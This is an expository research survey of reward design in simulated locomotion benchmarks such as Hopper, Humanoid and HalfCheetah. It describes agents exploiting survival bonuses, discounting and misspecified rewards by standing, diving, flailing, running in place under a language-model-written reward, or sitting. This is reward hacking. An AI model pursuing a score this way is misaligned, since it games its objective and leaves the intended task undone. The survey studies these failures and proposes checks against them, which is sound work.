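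A team can also keep the reward and change the search. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) describes a method that trains many agents at once and periodically replaces weak ones with variants of strong ones. On Hopper, the agents often learned to stand but not to move, and on Humanoid they often didn't use the knees. Comparing the agents less often at the start, every 5 million steps instead of every million, reduced the problem. Early comparisons had presumably favoured agents that stood safely over agents whose gaits were still unreliable. The result supports the view that standing was a local optimum, because changing the search helped agents escape it under the same reward.

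### Algorithms that score less than a motionless robot

Hopper, Walker2d and Ant give a bonus of 1 per step, so standing through a full episode earns 1,000, which is a natural reference score. Several published baselines fall below it. Mania and colleagues read competing algorithms' scores off the graphs in earlier papers, and their tables put DDPG at about 200 and TRPO at about 0 on Ant after 10 million steps. ARS scored far higher, at 2,072, but standing still would also have been enough to beat both baselines.

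On Walker2d after one million steps, ARS scored 894, and three other algorithms scored between about 800 and 1,000. Mania, Guy and Recht describe these results as similar. The scores are similar, but all four are at or below the score for standing still, and the table does not show whether the robots stood, fell after a few quick steps or walked badly. Only PPO, at about 3,500, had clearly learned to move.

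The reference score also helps in interpreting *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, in which Peter Henderson and colleagues ran four algorithms on several Gym tasks with five seeds each. DDPG had the highest mean return on HalfCheetah, 5,037, compared with 1,255 for TRPO. On Hopper, TRPO averaged 2,965 and DDPG 1,632. They explain that surviving until the time limit is a local optimum in Hopper, and that DDPG does this. They consider it unfair to present DDPG results on HalfCheetah alone.

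DDPG's mean return of 1,632 is too high for five hoppers that only stood, because standing earns 1,000 points. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 607 to 2,370, so the runs probably included some that moved forward and some that fell early. If the robots stayed up, the standing bonus hides much of the difference between the algorithms. TRPO's return is 1.8 times DDPG's, but 3.1 times as high after subtracting the 1,000 points for standing from each.

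The choice of implementation can determine whether a baseline passes the reference score. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of DDPG on Hopper with the same network sizes, and they averaged 1,632, 749 and 593 points. A researcher who used either of the weaker two as a baseline could report a large improvement even if the new algorithm only taught the robot to stand.

### Swimmer and the discount factor

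In Swimmer, an agent can earn a substantial return without swimming properly, even though there is no survival bonus. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, TRPO averaged 214 points, PPO 107, ACKTR (another policy gradient method) 50 and DDPG 31. Videos showed that a swimmer can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve still rises as if it were making progress. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend that papers show the learned policy in action as well as its returns.

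They call the flailing a local optimum. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) found a different cause for low Swimmer scores. Gym measures the swimmer's speed at its front joint. The robot can throw its tail forward to give this joint a burst of speed at the start, but the robot then gets stuck. A snake-like stroke is slower at first but continues for the whole episode.

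Discounting can change which movement ranks higher. In an invented example, the tail throw earns 1 point per step for 50 steps and then nothing, while the snake-like stroke earns 0.35 per step for all 1,000 steps. Their undiscounted returns are 50 and 350. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 39.5 and 35, so the tail throw ranks higher. With a factor of 0.9999, they are about 50 and 333, so the snake-like stroke ranks higher.

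Franceschetti and colleagues calculated the discounted totals for real Swimmer policies and found the same reversal. They conclude that the algorithms found the best behaviour for the objective they were given. Better exploration under that objective would not have helped. When the researchers raised the discount factor to 0.9999, TRPO, TD3, SAC and a related method all exceeded 300 points, although two of them were unstable.

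Researchers often used Swimmer to show that direct search outperforms reinforcement learning. The highest score Franceschetti and colleagues found in the literature was 362, from the direct search method ARS, while reinforcement learning methods had barely reached 100. Much of that gap came from the discount factor, which ARS does not use. Franceschetti and colleagues advise readers to reconsider the conclusions of papers that made this comparison on Swimmer. Another remedy, which Wang and Ba used in 2019, is to measure speed at the head, where throwing the tail has little effect.

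Discounting favours the diving Hopper in a similar way, although there steady hopping still wins by either measure.

### A baseline that does not sense its surroundings

A simple baseline helps show how much skill a given score requires. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, replaced the policy with a set of repeating movements. The target angle of each joint follows

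q(t) = a × sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Each joint has its own amplitude a, timing φ and offset b. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. Hopper's three joints therefore need at most 11 numbers. The formula does not use the robot's position, lean or speed, so one could compute all the targets before the episode begins.

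Raffin and colleagues tested their open-loop oscillator baseline on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Swimmer with ten seeds and one million training steps. Overall, it performed about as well as PPO and better than DDPG and ARS, but below SAC's best. On average, PPO's networks had 800 times as many parameters as the baseline, and SAC's had 27,000 times as many.

A respectable score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned to balance by reacting to sensor readings. However, the baseline's joint-angle controller helps to steady the robot by pushing each joint back towards its target. The researchers also chose a policy suited to rhythmic movement, whereas a neural network has to learn the rhythm.

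Simulated scores also poorly predicted which policy would work on a real robot. Raffin and colleagues trained a cat-sized quadruped in simulation, where SAC reached 0.81 m/s and the oscillators 0.55 m/s. On the physical robot, SAC's rapid, jerky commands produced only 0.04 m/s, while the oscillators reached 0.36 m/s. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual techniques for preparing a simulated policy for real hardware, so this does not show that SAC cannot transfer.

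In this comparison too, Raffin and colleagues removed the survival bonus for ARS, to match the original results, and kept the standard rewards for the other algorithms. They combined the five tasks into a normalized score, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the oscillators' best performance. A robot that only stands still gets credit on this scale. For example, if the oscillators' best Hopper score were 2,000 and a random policy scored 20, a motionless Hopper would score about 0.5.

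### Returns and behaviour in recent papers

Some recent papers report more than returns. Yasui and colleagues divided their HalfCheetah policy's movement into phases, and Fu and colleagues reported joint accelerations, torques and episode lengths for Humanoid. Both papers are about robot movement, so they probably show more of the behaviour than a typical paper introducing a faster learning algorithm.

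*AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the behaviour itself as the result. One of its cases, from 2024 work by Batra and colleagues, is a simulated humanoid that walked without using its feet. The paper explains that locomotion tasks commonly end an attempt when the torso drops below a set height, to keep the robot within an acceptable vertical range and make training more efficient. Gym's Humanoid has such a rule, but neither the rule nor the forward reward depends on which parts of the body touch the ground.

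## The same robot under two benchmarks

The ranking of algorithms can also depend on which version of a robot the researchers chose. Gym's Hopper has a counterpart in the DeepMind Control Suite, and Voelcker, Hussing and Eric Eaton tested whether algorithms that learn to hop in one version also learn to hop in the other. They trained each algorithm from scratch in each version rather than transferring trained policies, reasoning that an algorithm that does well on one benchmark should also do well on others with a similar objective.

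### Two robots called Hopper

Voelcker and Hussing name three differences. The DeepMind Hopper has an extra link in its torso and therefore a fourth motor. Its reward for each step always lies between 0 and 1. A fall does not end the episode, so a robot that falls receives no reward until it gets up.

The starting position also differs. Gym's Hopper starts upright, while Tassa and colleagues at DeepMind start theirs in a random configuration. ManiSkill, a robot simulation library with its own hop task, rotates the robot by up to half a circle in either direction and sets its joints anywhere within their range. If DeepMind's random start is similar, the robot often has to get up before it can hop, which Gym's Hopper never has to do.

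| | Gym Hopper | DeepMind Hopper, hop task |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | 3 | 4 |
| Measurements the policy receives | 11 | 15 |
| Start | upright, with a little noise | random configuration |
| Reward per step | survival bonus of 1, plus forward speed, minus a tiny control cost | 0 to 1, for torso height and forward speed |
| After a fall | the episode ends | the episode continues to step 1,000 |
| A return of 1,000 | standing still | the maximum |

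The physics also differs. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, point out that Gym's Hopper has more joint damping and more rotational inertia in its motors. Gym also uses shorter time steps and a more accurate method of calculating motion.

### Three algorithms on three Hoppers

Voelcker and Hussing tested three reinforcement learning algorithms. SAC learns only from the robot's real experience. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) trains neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, then trains SAC on short stretches of predicted experience alongside the real data. Aligned Latent Models (ALM) compresses the robot's measurements into an internal representation, predicts how that representation changes, and trains the policy on the predictions.

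They ran each algorithm with 30 seeds on Gym's Hopper, on Gym's Hopper without termination, and on the DeepMind Hopper. They included the second to test whether termination alone explained any difference between the other two.

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym without termination | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | learns the task | similar return | struggles, but earns some reward |
| MBPO | matches or beats SAC | struggles | earns nothing |
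| ALM | matches or beats SAC | similar return | earns nothing |

A paper that used only Gym would recommend the model-based methods, while one that used only the DeepMind suite would recommend SAC. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. DeepMind's rewards cannot be negative, so an average near zero means practically every run earned nothing. If all 30 runs of an algorithm fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is no higher than about 10 per cent.

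The lack of termination explains part of MBPO's failure, since MBPO did badly without it even on Gym's own robot and reward. This is plausibly because episodes that continue after a fall fill the training data with a robot lying on the ground, whose contacts are hard to predict. But ALM worked without termination on Gym and still earned no reward on the DeepMind Hopper, so something else must have caused its failure there.

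SAC and ALM earned similar returns, but their robots may have moved differently. In the Farama Foundation's version with termination switched off, the Hopper gets the survival bonus only for steps in which it is upright and within its limits, but it can still earn forward reward after a fall. At 2 m/s, a Hopper that pushes itself along the ground for 1,000 steps would earn about 2,000 points, compared with 3,000 for one that hops. Ending the episode at a fall rules out pushing along the ground, whether or not a learner would have found that gait.

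The experiment cannot show why ALM failed, because the body, the reward, the starting position and the physics all change between the second and third versions. Separating their effects would require hybrids, such as Gym's robot with DeepMind's reward and DeepMind's robot with Gym's reward. The settings may also have mattered, because Voelcker and Hussing took them from the original papers or reference implementations and used the same ones in all three versions, and all the algorithms were first tested on Gym. But MBPO and ALM still failed on the DeepMind Hopper after moderate tuning.

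### Why the model-based methods failed

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found the same pattern beyond Hopper. They compared the methods on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six seeds each. MBPO did no better than an untrained policy on six of the DeepMind tasks, including both Hopper tasks (hopping and standing), and ALM failed on the same six. Both algorithms learned once the researchers stopped training them on predicted experience.

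More tuning of MBPO did not help. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran it 441 times on the standing tasks for Hopper and Humanoid, with 174 combinations of settings. In the larger set of Hopper runs, the highest return was 93, reached in a single run that soon collapsed. SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps.

MBPO's learned model made very poor predictions on DeepMind's Hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil divided the size of the prediction error by the size of the true values. This ratio settled well below 25 per cent on all six Gym tasks, but above 100 per cent on DeepMind's Hopper tasks. Predicting zero for every quantity would give exactly 100 per cent, so MBPO was learning from predictions worse than that. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, MBPO improved but still did not match SAC on Hopper, so poor predictions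 were only part of the problem.

A later paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced much of the failure to two design choices in MBPO. The first is that one network learns to predict both the next state and the reward, without putting them on a common scale. Suppose its error is 2 for a joint's speed and 0.5 for the reward. The squared errors are 4 and 0.25, so training concentrates on the speed, even though an error of 0.5 is half the range of a reward between 0 and 1. On DeepMind's standing Humanoid, the predicted rewards clustered near zero while the real ones were much higher. Since 95 per cent of the training data came from the model, the learner estimated low values for all its actions.

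The second choice is to have the network predict the change in state instead of the next state. On the standing Humanoid, this made the predictions much less certain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil corrected both choices and tested the result on the seven DeepMind tasks where, by their later count, MBPO had failed. With both corrections, MBPO beat SAC on the five Humanoid and four-legged tasks and kept its good results on Gym, but neither correction was enough alone.

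The repaired MBPO still failed on the two Hopper tasks, although its predicted rewards no longer collapsed. DeepMind's Hopper has a touch sensor whose reading jumps when the foot hits the ground, and MBPO's smooth bell-curve predictions fit such jumps badly. With the sensor removed, the repaired algorithm matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. Gym's Hopper observations include only positions and velocities, so the sensor is another difference between the benchmarks, and it mattered a great deal, at least for standing.

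The robots collected almost no reward, so these failures are not degenerate solutions. But they do limit what we can infer from a low score. MBPO failed because of its predictions, while SAC learned under the same reward. Someone who saw only the scores might have blamed the reward or a local optimum.

### Results from newer algorithms

Model-based learning can work on the DeepMind Hopper. Voelcker and Hussing note that TD-MPC2, a model-based algorithm from 2024, does well there without termination. They put the best recent scores at roughly 500 out of 1,000, which is still far below the maximum. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also make an exception for DreamerV3, which trains on predicted experience too and learns the DeepMind tasks from very little data.

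Newer algorithms still rank differently on different benchmarks. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often tailor algorithms to one benchmark. They tested their own algorithm, MR.Q, with the same settings on 118 tasks from four benchmarks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) describe MR.Q as the strongest method overall for continuous control, but note that it performs worse than TD7, an earlier algorithm, on Gym.

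### Learning skills without a reward

The choice of Hopper can also change what an algorithm appears to learn. Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN) trains without any reward from the task. At the start of an episode it gives the policy a skill number, say from 1 to 20. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from the robot's state which number the policy received. The policy's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

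where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that number by chance. With 20 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator can only guess and about 3 if it is certain. The policy therefore learns 20 behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

The original DIAYN experiments used a Hopper whose episodes end when it falls, and the robot learned a variety of moving skills. When Voelcker and Hussing repeated the experiment on the DeepMind Hopper, the robot learned to hold poses. In almost all of the eight skills they show from one run, it moved into a position within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there.

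Their explanation is that a fixed pose is easy for the discriminator to recognise, so nothing in DIAYN's reward favours movement. The reward is therefore misspecified for anyone who wants moving skills, and the frozen robots are not stuck at a local optimum. On Gym's Hopper, termination probably compensated for this, because most contorted poses would exceed the limit on lean and end the episode. With few poses available, movement becomes a useful way to make 20 skills distinct.

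Voelcker and Hussing conclude that early termination is part of why DIAYN works as intended. Their evidence for this is weaker than in their comparison of returns, because they judged the skills by eye, used their own reimplementation, and compared a DeepMind robot with the original results on a Gym robot. Running DIAYN on Gym's Hopper with termination switched off would test the explanation directly.

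### Survival bonuses hidden in imitation learning

A learner can receive a survival bonus even when nobody has written one into its reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this in adversarial imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. A discriminator looks at a state and a command and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert. The policy earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. A common formula is

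r = −log(1 − D)

Since D lies between 0 and 1, this reward is always positive. If the discriminator assigns a 90 per cent probability to the behaviour being an imitation, D is 0.1 and the policy still receives about 0.1 for the step. After a fall it receives nothing, because the algorithm implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after the episode ends. The policy therefore gets more reward by staying up, however poor the imitation, just as it would with a constant bonus when falls end episodes.

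To see how much this contributes, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper without demonstrations, using a discriminator that output 0.5 for every state and command. The robot therefore earned a constant 0.69 per step. It still reached a return of around 1,000 under Gym's own reward, about a third of the expert's score, and outscored behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the expert's commands directly.

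Kostrikov and colleagues do not describe how their Hopper moved, but its score matches that of a motionless one, and a reward that depends only on survival is likely to produce standing. A paper could therefore report that an imitation method reached a third of expert performance on Hopper even though the method had learned nothing from the expert.

The same bonus does harm when the task is to finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a learner goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. For the learner's mixture of moves, an ideal discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, which earn rewards of 0.69 and 1.10. The step back earns about zero because the expert never makes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 1.78 and the detour 2.44,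 so the learner gains by delaying its arrival.

Other formulas have the opposite bias. The reward log D is always negative, so the learner has an incentive to end the episode early, as a thrashing Ant does. The reward log D − log(1 − D) can take either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily identifies the clumsy policy, so most rewards are negative and the learner again tends to end episodes early.

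Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator judge the end of the episode too. They add an artificial state that the robot enters after termination and never leaves, mark it with an extra input, and learn a reward r_a for it. The final step is then worth

r + γr_a/(1 − γ)

instead of r alone. If an untrained discriminator also output 0.5 in the artificial state, the robot would earn 0.69 per step whether it stood or fell, and the hidden bonus would disappear. If the expert never falls, a trained discriminator can learn to give the fallen state a low reward.

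They tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward and no artificial state, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it quickly learned to imitate them once the remedy was added. A later workshop paper, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), distinguishes survival tasks from tasks with a goal to complete. It proposes another reward formula that outperforms existing ones on tasks with a goal, including those that can end in several ways.

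### Whether researchers should justify their benchmarks

Voelcker and Hussing ask researchers to justify their choice of benchmark and explain how its features affect their algorithm. Labels such as "legged robot" or "Hopper" are too vague, because algorithms can rank in opposite orders on two tasks with the same label. Voelcker and Hussing want researchers to describe tasks by quantities that anyone can measure, and cite the "effective horizon", a measure of how hard it is to explore a game, as an early example. They also want studies of benchmarks to count as research.

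One can object that the two Hoppers are different tasks, with different motors, sensors, starting positions, rewards and consequences for falling, so we should not expect algorithms to rank the same on both. An algorithm that exploits frequent rewards may rightly beat others on Gym and lose to them where rewards are rare. Voelcker and Hussing accept that a difference in results might not be surprising, but say that such changes to the task should not matter this much when the robot and the objective are so similar.

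The similarity of the objectives is debatable, since getting up off the ground is a different skill from staying upright. But the reply also weakens the claims papers usually make. Few people need a controller for Gym's Hopper, and researchers report its scores as evidence about continuous control in general. If a fourth motor, a touch sensor and a new rule about falling are enough to make a different task, then a high score on Gym's Hopper is evidence about Gym's Hopper, and researchers have to show that the result extends to other tasks.

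## Attempts to repair the rewards

Researchers who borrow these robots often change the reward. The simplest change is to subtract the survival bonus during training, as Mania and colleagues did. Others have replaced the bonus with terms for posture, penalised a low body, or rewarded only fast movement. Most were testing something else, usually a new algorithm, so they rarely compared their reward with the default. But we can add up the terms in the new formulas, as with the old ones, to see which degenerate solutions they block.

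### Height and angle terms

Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, needed rewards that change smoothly. Their simulator calculates how a small change in a motor command would change the reward, and their algorithm uses this slope to improve the policy. A flat survival bonus has no slope, because it stays the same at every height until the robot crosses the limit. Their rewards use terms for height and posture instead. For Hopper, the formula is

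reward = forward speed + height term + angle term − 0.1 × sum of the squared motor commands

The angle term is 1 − (θ/30°)², where θ is the torso's lean, so it is 1 for an upright torso and 0 at 30 degrees. The height term is 0.3 at standing height and shrinks to 0 as the torso sinks by 0.3 m. Below that, it is −200 times the square of the further drop in metres. The episode ends when the torso has sunk 0.45 m, where the height term is −4.5. (These distances assume that the formula measures height from the standing position, as its negative limits suggest.)

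With this penalty, a Hopper diving at 1.5 m/s loses more reward in the last few centimetres of the dive than it gains by moving forward, whereas Gym's Hopper gains reward throughout the dive. The early part of the dive still earns about as much reward as a hop at the same speed. The penalty also stops when the episode ends, so a robot that cannot recover gets a higher return by falling quickly than by falling slowly.

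Standing still remains well rewarded. An upright, motionless Hopper earns 1.3 per step, as much as the forward reward for moving at 1.3 m/s. In Gym, standing is equivalent to moving at 1 m/s, so the new terms make it slightly more attractive. They make standing less attractive for the Humanoid, which earns 2.1 per step when upright and facing forwards. This is equivalent to moving at 2.1 m/s, compared with 4 m/s in Gym.

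For Ant and Humanoid, Xu and colleagues also reward the direction the robot faces, from 1 for forwards to −1 for backwards. A Humanoid that walks backwards in the rewarded direction has to move 2 m/s faster than one that faces forwards to earn the same reward. This discourages the backward walking that Mania and colleagues saw, but not the hopping on one leg. The term that rewards staying upright has a weight of only 0.1. An upside-down Ant earns 0.2 less per step than an upright one, which it can recover by moving 0.2 m/s faster.

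Xu and colleagues did not change HalfCheetah's reward, so a cheetah can still slide on its back without a penalty. A similar upright term would be easy to add. With a weight of 1, it would raise the reward by 1 per step when the cheetah is upright and lower it by 1 when it is upside down, so an inverted cheetah would have to run 2 m/s faster than an upright one to match its reward.

The experiments compare learning algorithms on the same rewards, so they do not show how much any of these terms changed the robots' behaviour. But the weight of a height term matters. Fu and colleagues trained a Humanoid with the usual bonus of 5 and a penalty equal to the squared distance from a target height, so a torso 0.2 m too low lost only 0.04 per step. The robots walked, but Fu and colleagues describe the posture as low and knee-locked.

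### A negative reward for a low body

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of MuJoCo ants and humanoids to compete in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs. At the end of a game, the winner receives 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. In sumo, both robots receive −1,000 for a draw, so two wrestlers that stand still each get the same penalty as a loser.

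An untrained humanoid cannot stand, so it would almost never win by chance. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the robots an additional reward at every step early in training. It includes a survival bonus, which gives a humanoid 5 points per step if its body is at least 1 m high and −5 otherwise. An ant receives 1 point per step if its body is above 0.28 m and −1 otherwise.

Giving the robot −5 instead of 0 for each step it spends on the ground doubles the difference between standing and lying down, and blocks any strategy that involves staying on the ground. The penalty matters most in environments where the episode continues after a fall. If a fall ends the episode immediately, the robot receives the −5 at most once, which is small compared with the 500 points of future bonuses that a Humanoid already loses by falling, at a discount factor of 0.99.

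The negative reward does not discourage standing. A humanoid that stands for 200 steps collects 1,000 points, as much as it gets for winning. Bansal and colleagues therefore reduced the per-step reward to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, so that only the result of the game counted afterwards.

Bansal and colleagues compared robots trained on this schedule with robots that kept the per-step reward throughout, in addition to the reward for winning. The sumo wrestlers in the second group just learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring. Their per-step reward consisted mainly of the survival bonus minus the distance from the centre, so it rewarded both behaviours. In the shoot-out, the defender learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Robots trained with the fading reward clearly beat those that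 kept it throughout. Bansal and colleagues did not test the negative reward separately.

EvoTorch delays the bonus for Humanoid, whereas Bansal and colleagues fade it out. The delay suits search methods that tend to get stuck when a bonus is present early on. Bansal and colleagues used PPO, which often needs a bonus to start learning. As the bonus fades, another reward has to replace it, and in their games this is the reward for winning.

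### Rewarding only movement above a set speed

A designer can also remove the reward for standing. In *Hyper*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested exploration methods on versions of Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Humanoid with no survival bonus. The robot receives 1 point for each step in which its forward speed exceeds a threshold, and nothing otherwise.

A motionless robot now scores 0, but a dive can still earn reward. If the threshold is 1 m/s, a Hopper that exceeds it for 80 steps before falling scores 80, or about 55 with a discount factor of 0.99. A Hopper that stays above the threshold for the whole episode scores 1,000, or 100 with the same discount. Hopping therefore ranks above diving, and diving above standing still. An upside-down cheetah that exceeds the threshold earns as much as an upright one, and neither earns more by going faster.

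Sparse rewards make learning difficult because a robot gets no credit for progress below the threshold. Standing, falling slowly and taking a first clumsy step all score 0, so the reward does not distinguish behavior that is closer to running. TD3 received no reward in any of its five runs on the sparse-reward versions of Hopper or Walker2d.

TD3 did learn these tasks when Wang and colleagues added a curiosity reward, which is higher in situations that a set of learned models cannot yet predict consistently. But the curiosity reward needs a weight too. On the tasks where they varied it, the ordinary curiosity method typically did best with a small weight and much worse with weights above 10. Their own method, Hyper, was less sensitive to the weight because it trains a second policy on the task reward alone. Replacing the survival bonus with a sparse reward therefore does not remove the need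 for tuning, and may only move it to the exploration method. These results are scores, so we cannot tell from them whether the successful robots ran upright.

### Separate objectives and labels for style

MO-Gymnasium's split rewards help readers notice some degenerate solutions but do not block any. A cheetah that lies still scores 0 for both forward movement and control cost, while one that runs has a high forward score and a noticeable control cost. The split scores still cannot show a property that no term measures, such as which way up the cheetah is.

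Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, measured such properties directly. They trained a varied set of HalfCheetah policies with SAC and recorded their movements. They then used short programs to label each moment of the recordings by speed, body angle, torso height, and the heights of the back and front feet. A new policy learned from these recordings alone to move in a way that matched whichever label the user requested.

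The policy's score was the share of time steps that matched the request. A policy that ignores the request averages 30 per cent, since each step has exactly one label per property. The method reached 78 to 79 per cent on the three HalfCheetah datasets.

To make the cheetah fast as well, they ranked actions by

A_style + σ(A_style) × A_speed

Each A measures how much better an action is than the usual one in that situation, for either the requested style or the task reward. The function σ converts A_style to a number between 0 and 1. When an action suits the style (A_style = 3), almost all of its task advantage counts, but when A_style = −3, only about 5 per cent does. This weighting raised the task reward while largely preserving the style, except on one HalfCheetah dataset, where the style match got worse.

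When Petitbois and colleagues gave priority to the task reward instead, the robots received more reward but matched the requested styles less often. Maximising HalfCheetah's reward therefore favours some styles, presumably the fastest ones, even though the reward has no term for style. A label for an upright body could prevent the inverted gait if the designer thinks to request it. The same labels could also help determine whether the inverted gait is a local optimum.

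### A survival threshold copied to a smaller robot

A reward that works on one robot can penalise the right behaviour on another. Fu and colleagues developed PhySA, their method for smoother walking, on MuJoCo's Humanoid, and reused the reward code when they tested it on a simulated Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid robot with 23 joints.

That code gave the survival bonus only while the torso was at least 1.1 m high. The G1 stands 0.793 m tall, so it never received the bonus and lost 10 points at every step, even when it stood perfectly.

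If a fall ended the episode, falling was now better than standing. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fu and colleagues used, a robot that stood indefinitely would lose 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points, while one that fell in the first step would lose 10. They describe the survival signal as inverted and the training as degenerate, but they do not report how the robot moved.

The repair took one line of code. It set the G1's threshold to 0.610 m, which is the same fraction of standing height as on the Humanoid (1.1/1.43, or 76.9 per cent). With this threshold, the share of steps that earned the bonus rose from 0 to 94.1 per cent.

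However, the G1 still did not walk more smoothly than with the comparison method. Its joint acceleration was 3.4 per cent higher before the repair and 1.7 per cent lower afterwards, but neither difference was statistically significant with three seeds. Fu and colleagues then tried 38 combinations of settings, and the best reduced acceleration by 4.8 per cent. The p-value for that result was 0.04, but one would expect about two results that strong by chance in 38 attempts.

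The threshold was therefore an error, but not the only obstacle. The simulator may be another. When Fu and colleagues moved the method to IsaacLab, a different simulator, and kept the humanoid body, the reduction was only 2.2 per cent. Making the smoothness term 50 to 60 times larger did not help. Within MuJoCo, a coarser simulation time step increased measured joint acceleration almost fivefold, so a penalty weight chosen for one time step can be far too strong or too weak for another.

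There may also have been little improvement to transfer, since the original gain on the Humanoid had mostly disappeared when Fu and colleagues repeated that comparison with three seeds. The G1 experiment changed both the body and the simulator, so it cannot separate their effects. Fu and colleagues suggest running the G1 in MuJoCo but have not yet done so.

### How people write rewards

Researchers often reuse reward terms. Bansal and colleagues say they took their per-step rewards from existing work and did not tune the weights, but they adjusted other parts of the reward based on the results. For example, their shoot-out defender receives 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end of a successful defence, because these rewards produced more realistic behaviour.

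Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of trial and error in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their computational experiments confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. They found signs of the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards. The locomotion rewards that Pagliuca and colleagues built for an evolution strategy are an example, since they mostly failed with PPO.

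Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge how good each situation and action is on its own, although a learner maximises the total reward over time. The survival bonus shows how this can go wrong. It seems reasonable to give a running Humanoid more reward per step than a standing one, and a standing one more than a fallen one. But over an episode, a Humanoid that stands safely collects more reward than one that runs briefly and falls.

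### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward code from a task description, but degenerate gaits can still appear. Fu and colleagues tested two such systems on MuJoCo's Humanoid. Text2Reward writes the reward once. Eureka writes several versions, evaluates policies trained on them, and refines the rewards over multiple rounds.

The Humanoid trained with Eureka's reward moved its legs back and forth on the spot and collected the survival bonus. Fu and colleagues tested three seeds for 50 episodes each after 10 million training steps. The robots ended within 3 mm of where they started, with their torsos at standing height. They were not very stable, and only five of the 150 episodes lasted the full 1,000 steps. According to Fu and colleagues, the reward had no penalty for staying in place.

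The returns would not have revealed this. The table compares the four methods after 2.6 million training steps, with three seeds each.

| Method | Average return | Average episode length | Return per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 879 | 186 steps | 4.7 |
| PPO with the handwritten task reward | 667 | 127 steps | 5.3 |
| Text2Reward | 626 | 116 steps | 5.4 |
| PhySA | 322 | 74 steps | 4.4 |

Eureka's robots did not learn to walk forward, but they had the highest return because they stayed up longer and collected more bonuses. The return per step is a better clue, since a Humanoid that received only the bonus, minus a small control cost, would have a value just under 5. But PhySA's value is also below 5, so only the distance travelled can show whether the robots learned to walk forward.

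This test shows that a language model can repeat the mistake in the handwritten Humanoid reward, which also scores staying in place highly. It does not show how often language models write such rewards, because it is one test of a rival method by researchers promoting their own. Text2Reward's robots did not improve on plain PPO either. Their episodes were slightly shorter and their movement slightly rougher.

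Fu and colleagues also used a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to judge the robot's appearance during training. Every 200,000 steps, the model rated a short clip on a scale from 0 to 10. PhySA converted the smoothed rating into a small reward and added the same amount to every step until the next rating. A rating of 6 added 0.05 per step, regardless of what the robot was doing.

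As Fu and colleagues point out, a constant like this can only change how much survival is worth. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.05 per step raises the implied penalty for falling by 5 points, compared with 500 from the Humanoid's default bonus. The reward was meant to improve the gait but had become a tiny survival bonus. In an early trial with a higher weight, the model rated a humanoid that was still falling over very low, and the policy learned to sit.

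Linking the ratings to individual movements might not have produced smoother walking either. Fu and colleagues had four vision-language models rate about 100 clips each, and all four tended to rate jerkier clips higher, with an average correlation of 0.66 between jerkiness and rating.

### Checks before publishing a reward

Several of these problems would show up in a few test episodes before any training. An author can run the following checks on a new reward:

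1. Score a motionless robot. Place it in its standing pose, calculate the reward for one step and multiply by the length of the episode. Simply switching off the motors is not enough, because many of the robots would collapse. This check would have exposed the G1's loss of 10 points per step.
2. Score a falling robot. Tip it forwards and add up the reward until the episode ends, both with and without the discount factor that the learner will use. Compare the totals with those for standing and for the slowest gait that would count as success.
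3. Score random motor commands. If the average reward per step is negative and a fall ends the episode, an untrained robot can gain by falling early, as a thrashing Ant does.
4. Turn the robot over. Calculate the reward for an upright and an inverted body with the same speed and effort. The difference shows how much faster an inverted gait has to be to win. For HalfCheetah it is zero.
5. Train several seeds and watch the runs with the highest returns. Report the distance travelled and the total for each reward term as well. A humanoid that has moved 3 mm is then easy to spot.

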